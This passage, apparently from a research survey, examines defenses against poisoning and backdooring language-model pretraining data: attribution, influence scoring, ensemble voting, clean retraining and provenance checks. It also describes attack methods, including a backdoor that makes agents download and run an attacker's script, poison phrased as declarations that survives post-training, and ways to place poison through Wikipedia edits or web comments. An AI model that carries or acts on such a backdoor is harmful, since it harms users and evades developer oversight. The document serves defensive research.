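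In a test on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small, this took almost the same time as ordinary training. A more accurate version that also accounts for overlap between documents in a batch took about twice as long. Computing the gradients separately was more than 30 times slower than either. When the researchers removed every document with negative credit and trained again, the model reached the same loss in about 25% fewer steps. This result is useful for improving data quality, but it required a second training run.

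The formula above is for plain gradient descent, but nearly all large models train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update using running averages of past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for Adam by approximating the rescaling as linear. With this method, GPT-2 Small trained at 95.1% of the normal speed and used the same memory. At Olmo 3's scale, a 5% slowdown would add a little over two days to the 45 days. Both papers timed their methods on a single GPU, so their figures don't include any extra communication in a run on a thousand GPUs.

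It is less clear how much accuracy the older formula loses under Adam. In different parts of their paper, Ding and colleagues report correlations from 0.11 to 0.84 between its scores and documents' true contributions, compared with 0.99 for their own method. Retrieval tests also give conflicting results. When a validation text copied part of a training document, Wang and colleagues' method ranked that document first among about 320,000. In a similar test by Ding and colleagues, with a smaller model and about 1,000 candidates, the older method ranked the right document 166th on average, and the new one ranked it third or fourth. The setups differ too much to attribute the conflict to the optimizer alone.

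A hidden trigger defeats the method for a simpler reason. The validation text must be chosen before training starts, and if none of it contains the trigger, the link between trigger and payload has almost no effect on the validation loss. Poisoned documents are then scored mainly on their ordinary text, with little or no penalty for the trigger and payload. Poisoned models score normally on benchmarks for the same reason. A gibberish payload might stand out as poor-quality text, but a fluent one would not. Adding examples of feared payloads to the validation text would again cover only those that somebody thought of.

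### Asking about influence afterwards

If the developer learns the trigger later, perhaps from a user's report or a successful trigger search, they then need to find the documents that taught the model to respond to it. The standard tool for this is influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training example had been given slightly more weight in training. They require a gradient for every training document at the final weights, which takes about as much compute as another epoch of training.

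*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces data value embedding, an alternative that takes less compute and is designed for models trained in one epoch. During training, the software saves a compressed gradient for each document. After training, it works backward from the last step and adjusts each saved gradient for the effect of later training steps. To find out which documents influenced an output, the developer takes the dot product of that output's gradient with each adjusted gradient, and doesn't have to choose the output before training.

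For a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1% of the Pile, an open text corpus, the stored vectors took 171 gigabytes, so the full corpus would take about 17 terabytes at the same compression. On one GPU, the method processed about 670 training examples a second, 16 times as many as the fastest implementation of influence functions. The researchers checked its accuracy against retraining only on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Like the original In-Run Data Shapley, the method treats Adam as if it were plain gradient descent.

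The same work suggests that tracing poison is difficult, because a document's influence on the final model falls most when later documents are similar to it. If 250 documents teach the same trigger, removing one changes little, and the early ones probably get the lowest influence scores. A few high-scoring documents could still give investigators a starting point for searching the corpus.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, used influence scores to change training itself. Their target was toxic language, and the method has four steps:

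1. A model that has already trained on the corpus computes average gradients for 10,000 examples of toxic text and for a set of harmless examples.
2. The software scores every training token by how strongly it pushes the model toward the toxic examples and away from the harmless ones.
3. It selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbors, up to 2% of the corpus, starting with the documents that have the most of them.
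4. A new model trains on the whole corpus with a modified loss. For ordinary tokens the loss is unchanged, and for selected tokens its sign is reversed, so the model learns not to predict them.

The researchers first tried deleting the documents with the highest scores under standard influence functions. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and deleting half reduced it by a third but damaged the model's fluency. Penalizing the selected tokens instead lowered a one-billion-parameter model's average score for its most toxic continuation from 0.59 to 0.12. Anti-Backdoor Learning also found that unlearning from a few examples worked better than deleting them. However, the token penalty reduced accuracy on a test of predicting a passage's last word from 50.9% to 46.4%. The researchers expect less damage with larger training sets; theirs had a billion tokens, which each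 model read four times.

Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on one GPU with a one-billion-parameter model, and 7.5 hours with a 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts. The data the smaller model chose worked nearly as well for training larger models. Scoring the 5.5 trillion training tokens of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would take about 800,000 GPU-hours at the first rate and 41,000 at the second. Olmo 3's main pretraining stage took up to 1.1 million GPU-hours, so scoring would add about 70% with the larger model but under 4% with the smaller one, if the GPUs are comparable.

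A developer who discovers a backdoor after training may not need to start again. When the penalty was applied to models that had already finished pretraining, about 400 million tokens of further training achieved most of the reduction in toxicity, with almost no loss of fluency. For the largest model tested, which has 2.8 billion parameters, that was 0.13% of the original pretraining compute. These calculations don't require knowing the trigger, but they do require examples of the behavior to be removed. Such examples are easy to collect for toxic language but harder for a backdoor, which hides its payload until the trigger appears.

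### Splitting the corpus and taking a vote

Other defenses need no separation signal, because they limit what any document can do whether or not it is poisoned. Levine and Feizi developed one of them, partition aggregation, for classifiers. It works like this:

1. The software assigns each document to one of *S* groups, or shards, by a rule that depends only on that document. Adding poison then doesn't move any other document to a different shard.
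2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard.
3. All the models answer each query, and the most common answer wins.

A poisoned document is in only one shard, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, then *k* poisoned documents cannot change the result as long as

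*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1.

This meets the standard of a proven guarantee but requires many models. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, the winner needs a lead of 501 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models, and with exactly 501 they must all agree. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) counts each document added or removed as one change. Replacing the text of an existing page therefore counts as two, so tolerating 250 altered pages would take at least 1,001 models.

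Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens equally among 501 models would leave each with about 0.5 billion, enough for 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, has almost five times as many parameters.

Training all 501 models would take about 0.2% as much compute as training the single large one, because Chinchilla-optimal training compute grows with the square of model size. Running them all for each answer would take about as much compute as running the large model, since they have 13 billion parameters in total. The obstacle is that the developer loses ability, because a vote among hundreds of very weak models is still weak.

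A larger corpus allows a larger model per shard, because the number of models needed depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. Splitting the 5.93 trillion tokens used to train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 into 501 shards would give each shard almost 12 billion tokens, enough for a model of about 590 million parameters. These models would be more useful than those trained on shards of a smaller corpus, but running all 501 would take over 40 times the compute of running the single 7-billion-parameter model for every token generated.

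### Voting on text

Voting is harder with text because each token depends on the ones before it. If poison changes the third token of an answer, the models vote on different continuations from then on. There are also so many possible answers that harmless differences in wording split the vote.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, which means that no *k* changes to the training data could alter the answer, from validity, which means that no *k* changes could produce a particular harmful answer. Validity is easier to guarantee and is often all a developer needs. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, counts the votes an attacker would have to move to make a chosen token win.

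Suppose 501 models vote on the next token, with 301 for "add", 150 for "pipette" and 50 for a dangerous alternative. An attacker would have to switch 76 votes from "add" to "pipette" to make "pipette" win, so the choice of "add" is stable against 75 poisoned documents. Making the dangerous token win would require switching 126 votes from "add", so the answer stays valid against 125 poisoned documents.

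They tested this on agents that choose which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison 249 examples to make the agents call a different tool. The agents chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Training all 500 models took under two hours on one GPU, but when that GPU ran them one after another, answering took 150 seconds instead of 0.3.

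The result covers only the fine-tuning data, so it does not solve the problem of 250 poisoned documents in pretraining. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model. If that model had a backdoor, every copy could inherit it and vote the same way. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would require training every model from scratch on its own shard.

Free text is also much harder to certify than a choice among tools. The researchers trained 20 models on shards of human preference data and tested whether the first token of an answer was stable against nine changes, which requires essentially all 20 to agree. It was stable for 46% of prompts with the best of three model families and 10% with the worst. On average, the part of an answer stable against nine changes was at most half a token long. The validity guarantee lasted longer, ruling out harmful continuations for eight or nine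 tokens. These models shared a pretrained starting point, and models trained from scratch on different text would presumably agree less.

Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The vote count applies to any prompt as it arrives, including one with a trigger. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure beforehand how strongly the models will agree on such prompts.

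### Fewer models, without a guarantee

The figure of 501 comes from assuming that one poisoned document gives an attacker complete control of a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many training labels an attacker would have to change to flip each model's vote, then finds the fewest label changes that would alter the ensemble's result. On CIFAR-10, 10 models analyzed this way tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels, at the median, than 1,000 models under the worst-case assumption. The exact calculation applies to idealized networks of infinite width and to attackers who can change labels but not images, so it cannot yet certify a language model.

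If an attacker needs at least *m* poisoned documents to flip one model's vote, *k* documents can flip at most *k*/*m* votes, rounded down. In Souly and colleagues' runs, 100 documents failed at every model size. If the true minimum were 101, 250 documents could flip at most two votes, so five models that all agreed before the attack would keep their majority.

Five shards would also help against an attacker who can't choose where documents go. If the developer assigns documents at random, 250 poisoned ones would put about 50 in each shard, give or take six, which is half the number that failed to implant the backdoor in the experiments. Each shard of the 260-billion-token corpus would have 52 billion tokens, enough for a 2.6-billion-parameter model, which is within the range of sizes tested. Probably none of the five models would learn the backdoor. This inference is untested and rests on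 a single payload, and an attack that needs fewer documents would get through.

The attacker could also plant five times as many documents. With 1,250, each shard would again have about 250. Because the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 250 per shard, 500 in total might be enough. Someone who can place 250 posts can probably place a few times more, so five shards make an attack harder but not impractical. Sharding could help more against a complicated payload. If the threshold of roughly 1,000 examples for the credential-stealing agent also held in pretraining, five shards would raise it to about 5,000.

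Some experimental evidence suggests that voting can help even when its guarantee doesn't apply. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than a vote among 20 models could provably tolerate. The most successful attack on a single model worked 48.9% of the time. Voting reduced that to 5.7%, the highest success rate of any attack on the 20-model ensemble. Each shard had the same poisoning rate as the full dataset but only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the smaller count from the effect of voting.

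The effect of splitting the training data into five shards depends on how much data the developer has. A developer with only enough data for one Chinchilla-optimal model would have to train smaller models. But the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 850 tokens per parameter, so five models of the same size could each train on about 170. Total training compute would stay the same, and each model would probably lose only a little quality. Answering each query would take five times as much compute, and for a widely used model, the total may well exceed the compute used for training.

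### A large model checked by a small trusted one

A developer could also keep the large model and combine it with a small one trained only on trusted text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, average the two models' logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities:

*z* = α · *z*_large + (1 − α) · *z*_small.

This multiplies the two models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and then normalizes the results, so a token needs a reasonably high probability from both models. Suppose the trigger makes the poisoned model assign 0.9 to the payload's first token and 0.05 to an ordinary one, while the trusted model assigns them 0.001 and 0.5. With equal weights, the ordinary token ends up about five times as likely as the payload token.

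The researchers fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 2 13B on 300 questions and phrases paired with insulting answers, then combined it with the 7-billion-parameter version. They measured how many tokens in its answers matched the planted answers.

| Weight on the poisoned model (α) | Tokens matching the planted answers | Accuracy on logic questions | Accuracy on predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|---|
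| 1.0 (13B alone) | 62.9 | 40.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.6 | 43.5 | 36.3% | 77.1% |
| 0.4 | 9.9 | 35.2% | 76.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 30.7% | 76.2% |
| 0 (7B alone) | 0.3 | 27.0% | 74.9% |

On the easier task, the mixture kept nearly all of the large model's advantage. On logic questions, it lost over a third of that advantage at α = 0.4 and almost three quarters at α = 0.2, where the poison's effect was nearly gone. Mixing in a trusted model can suppress the payload, but it also suppresses correct answers that the trusted model is too weak to find. The loss would presumably be greater if the trusted model were much smaller than half the size of the main one.

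A trusted model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, would add only 1% to the training compute and about 10% to the compute for each answer. Getting a small model that can be trusted is harder. The researchers treated the public 7-billion-parameter model as clean because they had added the poison to the other model themselves, and they acknowledge that most public small models train on similar web data. The defense fails if both models are trained on the attacker's posts. Small size doesn't protect a model from poisoning, so the developer would have to know where the small model's training text came from.

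## Whether later clean training removes the backdoor

Every defense so far needs either a way to find the poison or extra models to outvote it. Later training on clean data might remove the backdoor without either. Poisoned documents make up a tiny part of training, and what the model learns afterwards could overwrite what they taught it. The clean data could come from the rest of pretraining or from post-training. Both are already part of the ordinary pipeline, so if the overwriting is reliable, a developer needs no extra defense.

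### More clean text during pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested how further pretraining affects their German-switching backdoor. They poisoned the half-trained Pythia model with one of three mixtures until it switched language on nearly every triggered prompt, then continued on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly for all three mixtures. The rate for one mixture fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures, the researchers declined to propose a rule for which backdoors last longest.

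These were short tests. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 1,700 steps come to about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2% of the model's full training run.

In another experiment, they trained the last of their three Pythia checkpoints on five batches of pure poison and then finished the run on clean text, which took about 1,000 more steps. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in clean steps lowers the ASR by the same number of percentage points, so if it falls ten points between 100 and 1,000 steps, it falls only ten more between 1,000 and 10,000. However, the learning rate was near its lowest value of the run, so the clean text changed the weights less than it would have earlier, and the backdoor may look more durable here than it would in the middle of training.

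A short stage of clean training can also make a backdoor harder to notice. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when given a string that only resembled the trigger. These false activations disappeared quickly during clean training, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

Unlike the poison in either experiment, poison from the web is scattered through the whole corpus, so only the text after the last poisoned document counts as later clean training. With 250 poisoned documents at random positions, that text averages 1/251 of the run, or 0.4%. The models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch all ended with a short clean stretch like this, and their backdoors still worked when training finished.

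A developer would have to add a longer clean stage on purpose, and some already do something similar. Olmo 3's midtraining and long-context training use 150 billion tokens, about 40 times as many as the 1,700 clean steps on Pythia. Hu and colleagues list the effect of such a stage on poison as an open question. It can only help if the late text is clean, so developers would need to put trusted data last.

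### Four attacks after fine-tuning

The other source of clean data is post-training, for which developers usually curate the data privately. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pretraining and then measure what survived clean post-training. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. Then, using helpfulness and safety data, they applied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to prefer the better of two answers.

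Separate models were trained for each of four attacks. Three of the attacks were backdoors, while the fourth, belief manipulation, had no trigger and aimed to change the model's answers for every user.

| Goal | Behavior the poison taught | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | writing gibberish after the trigger | gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | repeating the prompt after the trigger | models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than unpoisoned models did under a handwritten attack |
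| Jailbreaking | complying with harmful requests after the trigger | no consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | favoring one product, or a false claim, in comparisons | a consistent bias toward the attacker's choice |

Clean post-training failed to remove three of the four behaviors. The exception was jailbreaking, though the trigger still often made poisoned models answer incoherently, which the safety classifier didn't count as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on only about 5% of the usual data, may have been too weak to learn a behavior as complicated as jailbreaking. Earlier in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues had found that safety training failed to remove backdoors, particularly from larger models, but they had planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model on large amounts of poisoned data.

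Jailbreaking may also have been different because safety training works directly against the payload. Its clean data contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, and a harmful request with a trigger looks almost the same as one without. Ordinary post-training has no examples that contradict a backdoor for writing gibberish after a particular string, because the string never appears.

An experiment by Souly and colleagues fits this reading. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples in which a German question gets an English answer. After 250 gradient steps, the ASR for switching to German was near zero, whether or not general instruction training came first. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned by fine-tuning, 50 to 100 such examples brought the ASR below 30% but not to zero. The examples train directly against the attacker's payload, German output. A developer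 who doesn't know the payload can't write them, except for payloads that safety training already covers. Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic post-training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with less poison. At 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%, and at 0.001% it still clearly survived post-training. The 0.001% rate is 1 million tokens out of 100 billion, a little over twice the 420,000 poisoned tokens that Souly and colleagues found sufficient before any post-training. For this simple payload, clean fine-tuning seems to increase the amount of poison an attacker needs only slightly, if at all.

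### A backdoor in a command-line agent

A backdoor that makes a model take actions could do much more harm than one that makes it output gibberish. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published the first test of whether poisoned pretraining data alone could plant such a backdoor. Their payload was a shell command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the command's effects at any time by rewriting the script.

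They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch for one epoch on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main runs, 0.1% of the tokens were poison, which for the stronger attack design meant 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. On average, every batch contained about four of them. The clean training that might have removed the backdoor came afterwards, in three stages:

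1. Supervised fine-tuning for five epochs on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them terminal tasks.
2. DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers chosen for safety.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks whose results the software could check automatically.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger is a sequence of unusual characters that the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The ordinary-string trigger is a kind of file path that occurs naturally on the target's machines, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything after training. They tested about 1,000 prompts per trigger and again defined success as at least one payload in 32 responses. The table gives the average over three training runs with different random seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

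| Parameters | Ordinary-string trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

Post-training did not remove the backdoor from the 4-billion-parameter model. With the ordinary-string trigger, the success rate was only 30.2% at the end of pretraining, with runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. It was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the pretrained model not yet knowing the conversation format used in the test. A test of the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that clean fine-tuning later makes usable.

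Without the trigger, the poisoned agents emitted the payload in at most 0.06% of responses, and the unpoisoned ones never did. After supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary-string trigger worked almost as often on file paths that appeared in no poisoned document (92.0%) as on paths that did (92.2%). This makes cleanup harder, because a developer who finds one path that sets off the backdoor and searches the corpus for that exact path may find few or none of the poisoned documents.

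The form of the poison made a large difference. Hu and colleagues compared demonstrations, imitation conversations where the assistant responds to the trigger with the payload, with declarations, which state the link between trigger and payload as a fact in ordinary prose. In the 4-billion-parameter model, declarations reached 92.7% with the ordinary-string trigger and 10.5% with the rare string, while demonstrations reached 3.2% and 0.0%. The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite. They suggest that a declaration teaches something more like a belief, which those conversations never correct and the model can apply in a format it did not see during pretraining. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, clean post-training removes habits better than it removes knowledge, and the poison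 that lasts longer is also harder to filter, because it has no conversation markup to search for.

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries produces the payload favors the attacker. On a single try, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload 50.9% of the time with the ordinary-string trigger and 1.8% with the rare string. The tries are far from independent. In one run with the rare string, the rate per try was 3.96%. If every prompt had that chance on every try, at least one of 32 tries would succeed on about 73% of prompts, but this happened on only 20.0%. The payload must have been fairly common on a small set of prompts and absent from the rest. An attacker with a weak backdoor therefore gains less from repeating the same request than if the tries were independent, and more from reaching many different users.

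### Fewer documents

Half a million documents is a lot for an outsider to place. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with one run each:

| Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Success within 32 tries, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The 20.0% comes from the most successful of the three runs that averaged 10.5%, so it is the right baseline for this comparison. The researchers attribute the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance. Both figures are above the zero rate on the same tasks without the trigger, but they amount to about 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000.

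One 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8%. The 4-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger corpus with the same number of poisoned documents, reached 0.8%. Dilution by clean text seems unlikely to explain the difference, because the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained with 500,000 poisoned documents and a higher poisoning rate averaged only 4.0%. Differences between random seeds probably explain much of the variation, and the sweep is too small to show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters more for this attack.

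With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five combinations of model size and trigger that Hu and colleagues tried. This weakens Premise 3, at least for this payload. Document length explains part of the difference from the gibberish experiments, whose documents were about eight times as long. The fair comparison by token count is with 2,500 documents, which contain about 500,000 tokens of poison. Roughly that amount was enough for gibberish at every model size, but it gave the agent backdoor a success rate of 1.4%.

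The model may never have learned the backdoor, or it may have learned it and lost it in post-training. Hu and colleagues can't tell which, because they can't test for the backdoor until post-training has taught the model to act as an agent. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoors, planted with about 1 million poisoned tokens, survived similar post-training, so post-training is unlikely to be the whole reason. Hu and colleagues' payload probably takes more poison to learn, because the model has to produce it exactly and in the middle of an unrelated task.

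These results support the earlier point that even a mediocre filter can help against a complicated payload. A filter that caught 90% of the 500,000 documents would leave 50,000, and if the model then behaved like the one trained on 50,000, success would fall from 20.0% to 0.8%. It is unknown whether the ordinary-string trigger is equally sensitive to the number of documents in the 4-billion-parameter model, because the only smaller amount Hu and colleagues tried there was 250.

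### A preference that fades

Graf and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they tested whether web comments could change a model's opinions. For each of three pairs of competing companies, they wrote short texts that favored one company, planted 40 of them, and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poisoning rates of 0.001% to 0.1%, and then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data.

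The score is how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The models did not generate answers for this test. Unpoisoned models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning at the 0.1% rate added to the score.

| Parameters | Added before fine-tuning | Added after fine-tuning | Share kept |
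|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, the effect was about the same at every model size, but afterwards the larger models kept much less of it. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the results in the last two rows are hard to tell apart from chance, but the drop from the smallest models to the largest is clear. When the planted texts had no labels marking them as questions and answers, the largest model kept none of the effect.

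At the 0.001% rate, the effect before fine-tuning grew with model size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points. Because larger models were trained on larger corpora, the same rate meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This is consistent with the number of poisoned tokens mattering more than their share of the corpus.

### Why the two trends disagree

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable after post-training, while Graf and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies' model sizes overlap, so scale alone can't explain the difference.

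The payloads have little in common. A preference without a trigger slightly shifts how the model compares two companies, and it can conflict with everything else the model has read about them, whereas hardly anything in the training data conflicts with a command that follows a trigger. The poison was also more varied in one study than in the other. Hu and colleagues used 500,000 different documents on 10,000 topics, while Graf and colleagues must have repeated their 40 texts thousands of times each to reach 0.1% of a corpus of 52 billion tokens. A model may memorize a repeated sentence without learning anything it can apply in a new conversation format.

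The studies also scaled their training data differently. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens per parameter, so their larger models were trained on more text and more poison. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Their larger models therefore got less training for their size, and the main runs can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of less training per parameter. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained for as long as a commercial one might behave differently.

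Graf and colleagues measured the effect before and after fine-tuning, so they could calculate how much of it survived. Hu and colleagues could measure the agent's behavior properly only after fine-tuning, so their larger models may have kept more of the backdoor or learned it better in the first place. Their 32-try measure can also turn a moderate tendency into a rate near 100%, while comparing two probabilities does not amplify the effect this way.

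The belief-manipulation models of Zhang and colleagues are a closer match for the implanted preferences, since Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of companies from that study. There, the bias survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. The fading may therefore depend on the recipe, and implanted preferences may not fade in general. Even if they do, that offers little protection against backdoors, because an attacker can choose a payload that post-training doesn't affect.

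## What the source of a document can and cannot show

A developer can also sort documents by provenance, the record of where each one came from. This needs no separation signal, because the developer can learn a document's origin without training on it. Provenance can cover four things, and an attacker has to control something different to get around each one.

| Record | What the developer learns | What an attacker has to control |
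|---|---|---|
| Web address | which site served the text | the site, its lapsed domain name, or any form on it that publishes strangers' text |
| Author of each passage | which account wrote which part of the page | an account, or nothing if the site takes anonymous posts |
| Time of collection | when someone copied the page | the page at that moment, perhaps only for minutes |
| Integrity of the stored copy | whether the text has changed since then | the page before anyone copied it |

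A page on a newspaper's website may contain a news article with a stranger's comment below it. An unaltered copy of the page with a correct date proves that the newspaper's server sent exactly this text on that day, but distinguishing the journalist's paragraphs from the stranger's comment requires a record of who wrote each passage.

### Pages that change

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that exploit gaps in these records. The first, split-view poisoning, works on datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images with their captions, and users must download the images from the original sites. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and choose what later downloaders receive. Controlling 0.01% of the images would have cost $60 in 2023.

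To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning only an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. They also trained an image–caption model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the data. The model misclassified 60% of the targeted pictures, but it trained for 32 epochs, so the result is weak evidence about a single pass.

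The second attack, frontrunning, matters more for text. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and instead publishes complete copies twice a month. If a vandal edits an article shortly before the copy is made and a moderator reverts the edit an hour later, the copy keeps the vandalism permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of public edit records that well-timed edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which is the basis for the extreme case of 400,000 poisoned documents. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers doubt that anyone could achieve these rates in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers.

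Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus that Zhang and colleagues sampled, but Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for the Olmo 3 models. The first figure is probably a share of tokens, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Even at the lower share, 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents would be about 11,000 in a corpus of 260 million, far more than the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

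### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed using cryptographic hashes to defend against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. The curator publishes a hash for each image, and the download software discards any image whose hash doesn't match.

By the time of the paper's 2024 conference version, six of the datasets had published hashes, and the researchers had added a check to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older collections of face images already included hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection verified them.

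The loss of usable data is probably one reason for the slow uptake. The researchers had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing, and a strict check would discard them all. A looser fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep images with such changes, but an attacker can craft an image to match it.

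Wikipedia could defend against frontrunning by copying its articles in random order over 24 hours. Moderators take about 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so an attacker who can't predict when an article will be copied would fail on about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply any reversions that trusted moderators make in that time. Moderators take less than five minutes to revert about 50% of the bad edits they eventually catch, and less than a day to revert 90%, so the delay would cut the remaining vandalism by a factor of five. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the 2024 version of the paper mentions no change to the snapshots.

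Neither remedy protects much of the bulk of pretraining text, which comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a corpus built from it doesn't depend on what the addresses return later. But poison that was already on a page when it was crawled gets a valid hash. No moderator reviews the web as a whole, and honest pages change so much that a large change isn't suspicious. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting only content that appears on many unrelated sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them, but they leave the details to future work.

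### Comments on trusted pages

A comment section lets one person put text on thousands of sites without controlling any of them. Graf and colleagues estimated how much of that text would end up in a training corpus with a method they call HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives curation)

They measured each one on a recent crawl:

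1. They scanned 181,857 pages for the marks that comment software leaves in a page's code and found them on 3.4%.
2. They replaced the existing comments on those pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the text extractor used for Dolma 3. The planted text survived 71.9% of the time.
3. They ran the rest of the Dolma 3 pipeline. Simple rules on length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, or 5.5% overall.

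The product is 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus.

The number of comments needed is much smaller than the number of pages tried, because 96.6% of those pages have no comment section. Dividing 250 by the last two probabilities gives about 6,300 comments. The English filter accounts for much of the loss, mainly because so much of the web is in other languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual corpus, also reports that about 40% of crawled documents pass such a filter. Someone who commented only on English pages would need about 2,600 comments, if English pages pass the other stages at the same rate as other pages.

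In a larger count of pages with comment software, only 84,429 of 372,883 accepted comments without an account. If that share holds generally, an attacker without accounts would have to try more than 800,000 pages to find enough open forms. Spam filters and moderators would push the number higher, but the estimate leaves them out because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites. The estimate also assumes that the crawler visits after the comment appears.

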